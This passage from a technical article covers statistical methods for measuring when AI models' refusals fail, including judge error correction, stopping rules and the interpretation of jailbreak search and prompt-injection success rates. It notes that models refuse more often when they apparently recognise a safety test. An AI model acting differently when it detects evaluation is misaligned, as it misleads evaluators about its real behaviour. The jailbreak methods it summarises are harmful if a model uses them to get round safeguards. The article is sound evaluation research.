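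The straddle and the local rules failed because they kept placing trials near the edges of the space, where uncertainty is high because a point has neighbours on only one side. A trial there reveals little about the interior. The problem gets worse with more dimensions because more of the space lies near an edge. On a single scale, 10% of values lie in the outer 5% at either end, but with six scales, 47% of all combinations lie that close to the end of at least one. On the six-dimensional problem, one local rule placed 99% of its trials near an edge.

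Yes-or-no answers add to the difficulty because each contains little information. In the vision experiment, the chance of a correct answer ranged from 50% to 100%, and the random variation of one answer at the 75% target (a standard deviation of 0.43) was almost as large as that range. The problem is somewhat smaller in refusal tests because the failure rate can range from nearly 0 to nearly 100%, almost twice as wide, while the standard deviation at a 50% failure rate is only slightly larger, at 0.5.

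The straddle is therefore a reasonable, simple choice for testing refusals on two scales. With six or more scales, a global rule is safer, and the tester should check by simulation that it beats evenly spread trials.

### The cost of each further scale

With 13 levels per scale, two scales have 169 combinations and three have 2,197. The tester can skip most of them if the refusal rate changes smoothly between levels, but each added scale still takes more trials, because the boundary is a point on one scale, a line on two and a surface on three. Suppose that finding the threshold for pressure on a single request takes 40 trials, and that the tester needs to find it at every combination of levels 0, 4, 8 and 12 on the other scales. That request then takes 40 trials with one scale, 160 with two, 640 with three and 2,560 with four.

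The tester needs fewer trials under the stronger assumption that pressure and obfuscation add up inside the logistic curve, because the boundary on two scales is then a straight line and each further scale adds only one parameter. The tester can check this assumption with some trials at high levels of both. For example, if a disguise makes the model fail to detect the harm, further pressure may have no effect, and the boundary will then bend.

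Framings with no natural order can't serve as an axis, so each of them needs its own surface.

### ProEval

The closest application to generative models is *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind released in April 2026. It uses a Gaussian process to predict whether a model will fail on a given input. The inputs have no levels. Two inputs count as close if other models tended to succeed or fail on them together or, where no such records exist, if their texts are similar.

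One of ProEval's two uses is to estimate a model's average failure rate. On four benchmarks, it came within one percentage point of Gemini 2.5 Flash's true rate with 8 to 65 times fewer samples than competing methods, and often needed only one or two. An estimate from two replies depends almost entirely on other models' past results, so it is unlikely to be accurate for a new model that behaves differently. Basing the estimate on dissimilar models raised the error by up to 100 times. ProEval therefore groups models by their past results and gives no estimate if a model's group has fewer than three members.

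The other use is to find failures. Huang, Zeng and colleagues treat this as sampling from a superlevel set, which contains the inputs whose failure score is at or above a limit. Among the inputs that probably belong to this set, their rule picks the one with the most uncertain score. Unlike the straddle, it doesn't favor inputs near the limit, so it collects failures without tracing the boundary. With questions from a fixed pool, it found failures in 46% to 48% of trials on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 17% for random choice. On a mathematics benchmark, it found them in 28% to 30% of trials, compared with 7%. The failures it found were more similar to one another than those found by random choice.

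None of this tested refusals. The four safety datasets measured whether models agreed with people's judgements of harmful content, and the search for failures covered only reasoning and mathematics. ProEval also treats yes-or-no results as continuous scores with normal errors to keep the calculations exact. The researchers tried a classifier like the one in Letham and colleagues' work, but it often did worse, and they consider the question open.

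### When a small change of wording flips the answer

All these methods save trials by assuming that similar inputs have similar failure rates. This assumption can be wrong for refusals. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, slightly altering a normally refused prompt sometimes avoided the refusal.

Suppose that wordings A and B of a request are similar enough for the classifier to give them a correlation of 0.9, and that $f$ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before the first trial. Many trials of A establish that $f(A)$ is −2, a failure rate of 2%. Before any trial of B, the classifier now gives $f(B)$ a mean of −1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.44, which implies a failure rate of about 5%. For a target of 50%, B's straddle score is −0.95, while an untested wording unlike either of them scores 1.96. If the model always answers B, the tester is unlikely to find out, because the rule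 will select other wordings to test.

ProEval's results contain a milder version of this error. When the method had no earlier results for a benchmark and relied on text similarity, it did worse than random sampling on three of nine datasets. On one of the safety datasets, its estimate of the failure rate was off by 26 percentage points, compared with 10 for random sampling.

A shorter length scale makes the classifier more cautious, but it no longer saves trials, since each one then provides little information about any other input. Using written levels as the axes and drawing a new wording for every trial works better. The surface then shows the average failure rate across wordings, and a wording that flips the answer raises that average slightly instead of being missed between two tested points. The tester still won't learn which wording flipped the answer, or how often a user who tries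 several wordings would succeed.

The tester can check the smoothness assumption by holding back a fifth of the trials, fitting the surface to the rest and predicting the held-back outcomes. If the surface predicts them no better than the overall failure rate does, neighbouring combinations have too little in common, and separate staircases are safer.

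## How certain a threshold estimate is

The earlier 15-trial staircase run gave a threshold of 6.0 when the tester fitted a curve from 0 to 100% with a slope of 1.2. Given the answers, the assumed curve and a prior that treats all thresholds as equally likely, the posterior probability that the threshold lies between 5.0 and 7.0 is 95%. This range is called a 95% credible interval. A 95% confidence interval, by contrast, comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated experiments.

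If the assumed slope is 0.6 instead of 1.2, the same 15 answers still give a threshold of about 6.0, but the interval runs from 4.2 to 7.9. A tester who doesn't know the slope should estimate it too, so that the interval includes the uncertainty about the slope. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that the judge's verdicts are all correct. Both assumptions are often false in tests of refusals.

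### Repeats are not new prompts

Suppose a tester sends 20 prompts at one level, ten times each, and half of the replies are safety failures. If the 200 replies were independent, the standard error of that 50% would be 3.5 percentage points. But replies to the same prompt tend to agree. The within-prompt correlation $r$ measures how much. It is 0 if repeats of one prompt are no more alike than replies to different prompts, and 1 if each prompt always gets the same verdict. With $m$ replies per prompt, the variance of the average grows by the factor

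$$1 + (m-1)\,r$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so the 200 trials are equivalent to about 36 independent ones and the standard error is 8.3 points. On a curve as steep as the one in the worked example, that is an error of about a third of a level. Repeating each prompt more often would hardly help, because 100 replies per prompt, or 2,000 in all, would be equivalent to just under 40 independent trials. Sending 200 different prompts once each would give 200 independent trials.

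The correlation depends on the temperature setting. In Larsen's data, Llama 3.1 8B's responses got mixed labels on 23.6% of the prompts at temperature 1 but on only about 5% at temperature 0, so repeating a prompt at temperature 0 adds almost no information.

This applies if the 20 prompts represent a larger class of prompts. If the tester cares only about these 20, the differences between them don't add error, and the standard error falls to 2.5 points.

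A hierarchical model handles both cases. It gives each wording $j$ of a request its own threshold $a_j$ and assumes that these thresholds are normally distributed around a typical value $a$:

$$p_j(x) = g + (1-g-l)\,F\big(b(x-a_j)\big), \qquad a_j \sim \text{Normal}(a, \tau^2)$$

The fit estimates $a$ together with $\tau$, the spread between wordings, and pulls the estimate for a wording with few trials towards the average of the others. With $J$ wordings, the variance of the estimate of $a$ is roughly $\tau^2/J$ plus the variance due to chance in the replies.

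The protocol proposed earlier used four wordings and 40 trials. If the wordings' thresholds have a standard deviation of one level, the choice of wordings contributes a standard error of 0.5 levels and chance contributes about 0.3, for a total of 0.58. Using 20 wordings twice each would reduce the total to 0.37 without adding queries. Using 40 wordings once each would reduce it slightly more, but then the tester couldn't tell a wide spread between wordings from a shallow slope.

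An interval for all prompts should be wider than one for only the tested prompts, but the two are easily confused. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) simulated tests with 20 to 100 items and ten replies to each, and fitted a hierarchical model of the success rate. The model's 94% intervals contained the true rate only about 80% of the time, probably because they described the average over the tested items but were compared with the population average. In this simulation, differences between items added as much variance as chance in the replies, so intervals that left out those differences would contain the population average about 82% of the time.

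### What repeats reveal about refusals

Sending a prompt repeatedly is still the only way to learn how reliably a model refuses it. Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, sent 100 harmful prompts to GPT-4o mini. When the model always picked the most likely token, it refused 98 of them. The researchers then sampled 50 replies to each prompt at temperature 1 to estimate how many prompts the model would refuse more than 95% of the time. The most probable number was 94, and at least one prompt had a very low refusal rate.

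Each prompt has its own posterior for the probability that the model refuses it. After $k$ refusals in $n$ replies, this posterior is a beta distribution with parameters $0.5 + k$ and $0.5 + n - k$. Ten refusals in ten replies give only a 69% probability that the model refuses that prompt more than 95% of the time, and 50 in 50 give 98%. Ten repeats are therefore too few to establish that a refusal is reliable, even when all ten are refusals.

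Longjohn and colleagues also tried choosing each prompt adaptively to reduce the uncertainty about this count as fast as possible. This helped in a separate comparison of two models' answers, but did not clearly help for refusals, because most prompts needed about the same number of repeats. The posteriors cover only the 100 prompts tested. Longjohn and colleagues also treated the prompts as independent, so a refusal of one prompt doesn't affect the estimate for a similar one.

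### When the judge is wrong

Suppose the judge catches a share $u$ of safety failures and misreads a share $v$ of refusals as failures. A true failure rate $p$ then produces an observed rate $q = up + v(1-p)$, which the tester can solve for the true rate:

$$p = \frac{q - v}{u - v}$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend correcting the observed failure rate for the judge's errors, using a method that dates from 1978. If the judge catches 95% of failures and misreads 3% of refusals as failures, an observed failure rate of 50% corresponds to a true rate of 51%, but an observed rate of 5% corresponds to a true rate of 2.2%. An observed rate of 3% could mean that the model never failed.

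Constant errors like these raise the floor of the curve and lower its ceiling, but they don't move the halfway threshold if the tester lets the floor and ceiling vary. They do shift thresholds for low target rates. In the worked example, the observed rate reaches 5% at about level 0.8, but the true rate doesn't reach 5% until level 3.2.

The tester has to estimate $u$ and $v$ from replies that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty of its own. With $n$ trials, $m_0$ labelled refusals and $m_1$ labelled failures, the variance of the corrected rate is about

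$$\frac{1}{(u-v)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + \frac{(1-p)^2\,v(1-v)}{m_0} + \frac{p^2\,u(1-u)}{m_1}\right]$$

Extra trials shrink only the first term. At a true rate of 5%, with 100 labelled replies of each kind, the other two terms leave a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, or about half a level in the worked example. Nearly all of that error comes from uncertainty about how often refusals are misread, so labelling 1,000 refusals instead of 100 would cut it to 0.6 points, while labelling more failures would barely reduce it. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set first and using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

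The table below combines the errors for the worked example, given as standard errors in levels. The figures apply if the tester has corrected for the judge's errors and placed the 40 trials around the target. Since the errors are independent, their squares add.

| Source of error | Halfway threshold | 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in 40 trials | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Four wordings with a spread of one level | 0.5 | 0.5 |
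| Judge's error rates, from 100 labelled refusals and 100 labelled failures | 0 | 0.5 |
| Combined | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The 95% interval for the 5% level extends about 2.4 levels either side of the estimate, which is too wide for most purposes on a 12-level scale. More trials would do the most to narrow it, but for the halfway threshold, adding wordings would help more.

The correction assumes that the judge has the same error rates at every level. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives reason to doubt this. It compared automatic judges with 6,642 human labels and found that accuracy varied with the attack, the tested model and the topic, and often fell close to chance. These results overstate the problem for ordinary replies, because people labelled only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the easy refusals. But the variation still matters for a graded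 test. If a model's true failure rate is 2% at every level, and the share of refusals that the judge misreads rises from 1% at the bottom of the scale to 15% at the top, the observed failure rate climbs from 3% to 17%, and the tester would see a psychometric function produced entirely by the judge's errors.

The labelled replies should therefore come from every part of the scale and, when the tester compares two models, from both models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that sharing one set of labels between models needs justification, and that even a modest remaining bias can reverse the order of two nearly tied models.

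### When earlier answers choose the levels

Staircases and Bayesian methods choose each level based on earlier answers, which might seem to bias the result. For a Bayesian estimate it doesn't. The probability of a whole run under a given curve is a product over the trials:

$$\prod_n P(z_n \mid x_n, \text{curve})\; P(x_n \mid \text{earlier trials})$$

The second factor, the probability that the method picks level $x_n$, is the same for every candidate curve, so it cancels when the tester normalizes the posterior. The probability of stopping after a given trial cancels in the same way. This requires that the rules for picking levels and stopping use only the recorded levels and outcomes, that the analysis includes every trial, and that the prior doesn't depend on the answers. A tester who discards runs that seemed to go wrong breaks the second condition. The result also depends on the model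 being right, so if repeats of a wording are correlated, the formula needs the hierarchical term.

Simple averages, however, can be biased when earlier results determine how many trials are run. Suppose a model fails on half of all trials at some level, and the tester tries once, stops after a failure, and otherwise tries once more. The recorded failure rate is 100% in half of the runs, 50% in a quarter and 0% in the last quarter. These rates average 62.5%, although the true rate is 50%. Dividing total failures by total trials across all runs gives the right answer. In a staircase, too, each answer affects how many more trials a level receives, so the tester shouldn't treat the raw failure rate at each level as if it came from a fixed number of trials.

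Ordinary confidence intervals also become unreliable if the tester keeps checking them. A test's false alarm rate rises from 5% to about 19% if the tester checks the results at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant one. Confidence sequences avoid this because their stated confidence level applies to all of their intervals together, however often the tester looks. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) constructs them for a new model's performance on a fixed set of questions, and uses earlier models' results to choose the questions that narrow the interval fastest.

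Stopping a test once the interval is narrow can bias the slope estimate, even when the posterior is correct. The runs that end soonest are often those whose answers happened to look consistent, so their estimated slopes tend to be too steep. Requiring a minimum number of trials limits this bias. On the simple curve with a slope of 1.2, a 95% interval one level wide takes at least 43 trials even without a set minimum.

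### Optstop

AISI's *Optimal stopping* presents optstop, a tool that stops an evaluation when its results are precise enough. Sampling ends when either of two rules is met. The first is met when the credible interval is narrower than a set limit. Pilditch, who describes the method in detail, used 97% intervals and a limit of five percentage points. The second is met when the interval has practically stopped shrinking. Both rules apply to single items and to whole groups, such as one model on one benchmark. The second rule needs care because it can end sampling while the interval is still wide, since every interval shrinks more slowly as trials accumulate.

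When the estimated success rate is below 1%, Optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the limit. This safeguard keeps it from stopping before a rare success has had a chance to appear. In a simulation with a true rate of 0.65%, Optstop stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7% without the safeguard, but continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8% with it. The safeguard doesn't apply to very high rates, so for a model that refuses 99.5% of the time, it switches on only if the tester scores safety failures, rather than refusals, as successes.

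Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, each with about 200 items and ten repeats. Every planned trial ran, and the tool recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved 57% to 97% of the trials, and the scores at that point differed from the full scores by 0.6 percentage points on average. The tasks covered mathematics, science, general knowledge and writing, but not refusals. With yes-or-no scoring, which a refusal test uses, the savings were 59% to 84%. For every type of scoring, the savings were smallest for scores in the middle of the range, where a threshold search places its trials. The savings also depend on how many trials were originally planned, and Pilditch expects them to be smaller when fewer are planned.

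A tester can't simply use Optstop with a staircase, because Optstop assumes that items within a group arrive in random order. Pilditch warns that choosing items adaptively can invalidate its decisions. Optstop's statistical model has no term for the level, so a run of hard levels would look like a change in the language model's success rate. With fixed levels, the tester can make each level its own group. In an adaptive search, the tester can apply the width rule to the posterior for the threshold, which accounts for the level.

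*An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion* (Ishibashi, Matsui and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that can estimate a boundary on two scales. It classifies each combination of levels as above the target, below it, or within a stated margin of it. The search stops when the chances of misclassification, summed over all combinations, fall below a limit such as 5%. If the statistical model is right, there is then at least a 95% probability that all the classifications are correct. The model assumes normally distributed measurement errors, so the calculation would have to be adapted for a test with yes-or-no answers.

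### Errors outside the interval

If the fitted curve is wrong, more trials can narrow the interval around the wrong threshold, as happened with Psi in the simulations described earlier. Comparing the curve with the raw results can reveal the error. If the curve predicts a 10% failure rate at level 3 and the model failed in 8 of 20 trials there, the curve is wrong.

A hierarchical interval accounts for new wordings only if they resemble those in the test. If the tester writes tidy paragraphs and users write fragments in several languages, the interval doesn't apply to the users' prompts. An estimate for one version of a model is also no evidence about another version that replaces it without notice. Repeating some trials at the end of a test can reveal a change, but 20 trials at the start and 20 at the end would reliably show only a threshold shift of more than one level.

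The hardest error to rule out is that the model detects the test and behaves differently. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) sampled 500 replies from Qwen3-32B to each of 55 harmful prompts, chosen because they often led the model to mention being tested. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its written reasoning didn't mention a test, 42.6% when the reasoning suggested a capability test, and 79.8% when it suggested a safety test. Part of the gap may come from the prompts, since those that look most like safety tests may also be the most plainly harmful.

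Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, identified neurons whose activity changed when a model wrote about being tested, and held 5,000 of them at their usual values. This almost eliminated mentions of tests. In QwQ-32B it also reduced refusals, even among replies that mentioned no test. The loss of the written remarks explained only 4% to 10% of that drop, and about half of it came from the same neurons contributing directly to refusal. Removing replies that mention a test is therefore not enough to correct a threshold. The experiment also doesn't show that recognising a test caused the rest of the refusals, because the neurons may have several functions.

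The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models that remarked on being tested behaved much as they otherwise did, and a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. If recognition makes a model more cautious, the measured threshold will be too high. Heavily disguised prompts may also look more artificial than plain ones, which would make recognition more common towards the top of the scale and lower the measured ceiling. Tests written to resemble real use reduce the risk, but no analysis of the test's answers alone can rule it out.

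### What a threshold report should state

- The exact model version, the dates of the test, the temperature and the system prompt.
- The scale, with a description of each level and the evidence for their order.
- The target failure rate, and how the judge scored partial answers and confused replies.
- The number of requests and wordings, where they came from, and whether the threshold describes only these or others like them.
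- The rules for choosing levels and for stopping, with any trials left out of the analysis.
- The assumed curve, the prior, any parameters fixed in advance, and the estimated slope, floor and ceiling.
- The threshold with its interval, or "not reached", and the sources of error that the interval includes.
- The counts of refusals and safety failures at each level, by wording, so that others can fit a different curve.
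- The judge's two error rates with their own intervals, the levels and models that the labelled replies came from, and whether the tester corrected the results.
- The refusal rate on harmless requests at the same levels.
- How often the model mentioned being tested, at each level.

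## What red-teaming and jailbreak search measure, and what their queries buy

So far, developers' safety reports seem to contain no thresholds at which refusals fail. They record how long experts needed to get past refusals, how many prompts from a fixed adversarial set the model refused, or how often an automated search succeeded within its budget. These figures depend on how hard someone tried as well as on the model, so they are difficult to compare.

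### Expert hours, fixed sets and automated search

A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests, and the time experts need to find one is a common measure of a system's safeguards. UK AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart. The institute's experts took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests in one system and more than 7 hours in the other, about 40 times as long. They found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested.

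The time needed to jailbreak a model also depends on the kind of request. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of the institute's red team described a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the team needed about 6 hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

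Each of these times seems to come from a single search. If a search were equally likely to succeed in any minute, however long it had already run, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the average times would be about 1.1 to 1,600. Experts learn as they go, so real search times probably vary less than this assumption implies. The slower system is very likely harder to jailbreak, but the factor of 40 is only a rough guide to how much harder.

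The measured time also depends on the experts' access. OpenAI gave UK AISI's team prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off some protections during parts of the testing. An outsider without this access would probably need longer, so times measured with and without it aren't comparable.

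Developers also pay outsiders to look for jailbreaks. SC Media, citing the system card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, reports that a public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, and two attempts worked on single, simpler tasks. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions produced none. These counts describe the whole product rather than the model's refusals. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 has classifiers that detect requests about cyberattacks and pass them to an older model, so an attempt can fail without Fable 5 refusing.

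Testing a model on a fixed set of prompts measures how often it refuses, rather than how long it takes to find a jailbreak. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the share of adversarial prompts that the model refused, with 95% intervals. In a separate post, OpenAI reports refusal rates of 91.5% for Astra and 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on its cyber jailbreak evaluations.

Attacker models wrote the system card's prompts to get past earlier GPT models, and OpenAI notes that low scores for those models are therefore expected. Selecting prompts this way can create a large gap between equally safe models. If two models each fail on 10% of all possible prompts, independently of each other, and the attackers keep only prompts that make the older model fail, the older model refuses none of the set and the newer one refuses 90%. Half of the system card's prompts came from an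 attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. This helps to show that Astra didn't just learn one attacker's style, but it doesn't remove Astra's advantage over the earlier models.

An automated search sends one prompt after another and usually stops at the first safety failure. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated red-teaming of Astra took 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the compute used to run Astra. Results depend on the number of attempts allowed. In an outside test of prompt injection, where text that an agent reads contains hidden instructions, the estimated chance of at least one attack succeeding in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol.

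Resistance to jailbreaking can also be measured in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares four models by the cost of jailbreaking each one reliably, and reports a more than hundredfold spread. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. That figure is a lower limit on the cost, equivalent to "not reached" in a threshold test.

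### What an attack success rate counts

An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack causes a safety failure within its budget. A bigger budget can therefore raise the rate even if each attempt is no more effective.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for comparing these rates. The underlying quantities must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and the reported rates must measure those quantities accurately (measurement validity).

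An earlier study did not meet the first condition. It reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival on the same Llama 2 model. It generated 392 replies to each request with its own method, eight under each of 49 sampling settings, and judged the most promising one, but generated only one reply with the rival method. If the model's refusal has a 1% chance of failing on each reply, the chance that it fails at least once in 392 replies is 98%.

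Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment to see whether the sampling settings affected the success rate. The rate stayed near 20% with one reply per request, except at the highest temperatures, but rose with temperature when there were 49 replies per request. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed on any one try, but gave others that had almost no chance a small one, which is often enough to produce a success in 49 tries.

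They also sent 160 requests to another Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a high temperature and without any jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of 17 published jailbreak methods had scored 88% on this model with about as many attempts, and most had scored below 60%. The judges differed, so the comparison is approximate. Still, a study that allows many attempts should show that its method beats resending the same request.

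*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* provides a starker example. The success rates mentioned earlier were 100% under the check for refusal phrases and 50% under a strict judge model that also assessed how specific and convincing each answer was. Both came from asking each unchanged request 100 times. When the same model answered each request once, the rate was zero under every scorer.

The choice of requests can make a measurement invalid. Many of the 160 requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of ten requests about political activities, only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the model complied. Answers to harmless requests inflate both the published success rates and the 83% for simple repetition.

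Errors by the judge can also make a comparison between models misleading. Suppose two models each comply with half of all harmful requests, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the measured compliance rates can still be 60% and 46% if the judge's mix of false positives and false negatives differs between the models.

The choice of judge can move an attack from first to last in a ranking. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* compared eight attacks on three small open models. One attack came first under the check for refusal phrases, with a success rate of 96.0%, and last under the strict judge, with 2.7%. In 31 of 50 final replies, one model only restated the request instead of answering it.

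*GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 jailbreak studies and scored ten methods against a written list of what a harmful answer to each request must contain. Earlier studies had claimed success rates above 90% for some of the methods, but the best reached only about 30%. The tested models are now old, and part of the drop comes from redefining success to allow partial credit. A reply with a third of the listed points counts as a third of a success, while most older studies would have counted it as a full success or a failure.

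### Comparing attacks at equal numbers of calls

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, gave 11 attack methods the same maximum number of calls to the tested model, $B$. Each search stopped at its first success. If $s_i(B)$ is 1 when any of the first $B$ calls for request $i$ succeeds and 0 otherwise, the success rate over $n$ requests is

$$\text{ASR@}B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(B)$$

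They plotted this rate at every budget up to 100 calls, using 200 harmful requests. The table compares two methods on Llama-3.1-8B. TAP uses a second language model to run the search, and Best-of-N draws random variants of the request:

| Method | Success within 5 calls | Success within 100 calls | Average calls used |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 60.5% | 91.5% | 16.2 |
| Best-of-N | 43.5% | 96.0% | 27.4 |

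TAP is stronger than Best-of-N when each attack is limited to 5 calls, but weaker at 100, so a single success rate isn't enough to compare them. Across five models, Best-of-N had an average success rate of 81.3% within 100 calls, a higher rate than six of the seven methods that rely on a second language model.

Rankings also depend on the tested model. Rainbow Teaming, another method that uses a second model, succeeded on 98.0% of requests to Llama-3.1-70B but on none of the requests to one of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models. A low success rate for one attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe from others.

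He and colleagues count calls to the tested model because every attack of this kind needs them, companies limit them, and anyone can count them. They track calls to the attacker's model separately. The method that used the fewest calls to the tested model, 3.9 on average, needed many calls to the attacker's model, and no method that relied on a second model kept both counts low.

The average number of calls counts each request on which the attack never succeeds as 100 calls, the cap, so it overstates the average number needed for a success. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP never succeeded on 8.5% of requests, and these contribute 8.5 of its average of 16.2 calls. On the remaining requests, it used about 8.4 calls on average. Raising the cap from 100 to 1,000 would probably increase the overall average, even with the same attack and model.

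Even with equal budgets, a judge's errors can inflate the measured success rate. A single safety model, LlamaGuard4, judged the comparison, which allowed up to 100 replies per request, and each reply was another chance for a false alarm. If LlamaGuard4 misclassified 1% of refusals as compliance, it would count a successful attack on 63% of the requests that the tested model had refused all 100 times.

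An equal limit on calls doesn't always make a comparison fair either. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, one attack scored 32% with a single reply per request, and another scored 64% with up to 25. When both could use at most five, the first scored 66% and the second 16%. But the second attack also had only one starting point instead of five, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the reversal came from the number of replies.

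### Time to the first failure

Medical statisticians have a similar problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They know only that those patients lived at least that long. Survival analysis, the set of methods for such data, also suits a search that runs out of budget before finding a jailbreak.

Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, applied them to AI agents. A language model played a user with a harmful aim and tried up to ten plans for each of 176 task prompts, with at most ten turns per plan. It stopped as soon as a plan succeeded. Time here is the number of plans tried. If $S$ is the number of the first plan that succeeds, the discovery function and the hazard are

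$$D(s) = P(S \le s), \qquad h(s) = P(S = s \mid S \ge s)$$

$D(s)$ is the share of tasks on which the agent has failed by plan $s$. The hazard is the chance that plan $s$ succeeds given that no earlier plan did. It is the same kind of conditional rate calculated earlier for agents under rising pressure.

Talokar and colleagues estimated $D$ with the Kaplan–Meier method, which can handle runs that end early without a success. In their experiment, every unsuccessful run ended after ten plans, so the method gives the same result as counting successes. The method would be more useful if some runs had ended earlier, for example because a company blocked the tester's account.

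To summarise the curve in one number, they added up its values:

$$\text{RMJD} = \sum_{s=1}^{10} D(s)$$

RMJD stands for restricted mean jailbreak discovery. Suppose two agents have each failed on 60% of tasks after ten plans. If all of the first agent's failures came on the first plan, its RMJD is 6.0. If all of the second agent's came on the tenth, its RMJD is 0.6. The final attack success rate is the same for both, but the first agent is much easier to misuse. RMJD is closely related to the average used in *Fair ASR*, since the average number of plans tried equals $10 - \text{RMJD} + D(10)$.

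Of the five models tested in English, Qwen3-Next was the easiest to misuse and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the hardest, with success rates of 82.9% and 25.9% on prompts that did not name the tools to use. The ranking was similar at every number of plans. In human checks of several hundred samples, at least 98% of the refusals and completed steps that the judges reported were real.

The hazard can also be used to measure the effect of a single factor, such as language. Talokar and colleagues fitted a Cox model, which gives each task its own baseline hazard and multiplies it by a constant for each language. For Gemini 3 Flash, attacking in Urdu instead of English multiplied the hazard by between 1.18 and 2.08 (95% interval). For Qwen3-Next, Telugu multiplied it by between 0.44 and 0.74. GPT-5.1 showed no clear differences. Talokar and colleagues attribute much of Qwen3-Next's lower hazard to clumsy tool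 use in the languages where it was lower. The agent attempted the harmful task but didn't complete it, so the lower hazard doesn't mean that it refused more often.

A discovery curve resembles a psychometric function, but its horizontal axis is the number of plans tried, and the tenth plan is not necessarily stronger than the first. The number of plans at which the curve reaches 50% is therefore a threshold of the attacker's effort, not of pressure, framing or obfuscation.

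### Search beside threshold estimation

| | Search that stops at the first success | Threshold estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Can this attack obtain a safety failure within its budget? | At what level does the failure rate reach the target? |
| Output | An input that worked and the number of calls it took | A level, with estimates of the slope, floor and ceiling |
| Stopping rule | The first safety failure or the end of the budget | A set number of trials or a narrow enough interval |
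| Use of refusals | They may guide the next attempt, but the result records only how many there were | Each one enters the estimate, along with its level |
| Uncertainty | Usually an interval for the success rate over many requests, none for a single request | An interval for each request's threshold |
| Cost per request | From one call to the whole budget, and highest when refusals hold | About 40 trials for a halfway threshold, and more for a low target rate |

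Suppose a tester has 100 requests and a scale of 12 levels. Sending each request ten times at every level takes 12,000 queries. An adaptive method with 40 trials per request takes 4,000.

Evenly spread trials and staircase trials estimate the halfway threshold with nearly the same precision. On the simple curve from 0 to 100% with a slope of 1.2, the standard error is about 0.29 levels for 120 evenly spread trials and 0.30 for 40 staircase trials. The extra 8,000 queries in the evenly spread design help check the curve's shape and provide more data about its floor and ceiling, and the tester can send them all at once. Adding a harmless counterpart to every trial doubles the number of queries in both designs.

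The cost of a search depends on the model. At the average rates that He and colleagues measured for TAP, 100 requests would take about 1,620 calls to Llama-3.1-8B but about 8,570 to one of the gpt-oss models. The search is cheaper than the adaptive threshold test on the weaker model and more than twice as expensive on the stronger one. It also needs calls to the attacker's model. (Both methods need a judge.)

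Suppose that a search makes a refusal fail on its fifth query. That is an eighth as many queries as 40 trials, but it shows that the refusal can fail rather than estimating the level at which it does. If every query had the same chance of success, a first success on the fifth try would be compatible with any chance between about 0.5% and 60%. On the worked example's curve, which has a floor of 2% and a ceiling of 90%, that range includes every level from 0 to about 6.5, more than half of the scale.

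The uncertainty is greater in a real search, because each query may differ from the last in several ways, so there is no single probability of success to estimate. A good search also moves towards inputs that nearly always work, and further replies to those inputs give hardly any information about the threshold.

A search is efficient only relative to a stated question. If the tester wants to know whether a request can ever get a harmful answer, five queries are enough and the other 35 are unnecessary. But five queries barely begin to measure how much pressure the refusal withstands.

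### Failures off the scale and losses along it

The best argument for search is that a threshold test can only find failures on a scale that somebody has prepared. A model might refuse at every level of pressure and obfuscation the tester thought of and still comply with some unfamiliar kind of input, which a determined attacker is free to try. The jailbreak that took UK AISI's experts more than 7 hours was new, so no existing scale could have contained it.

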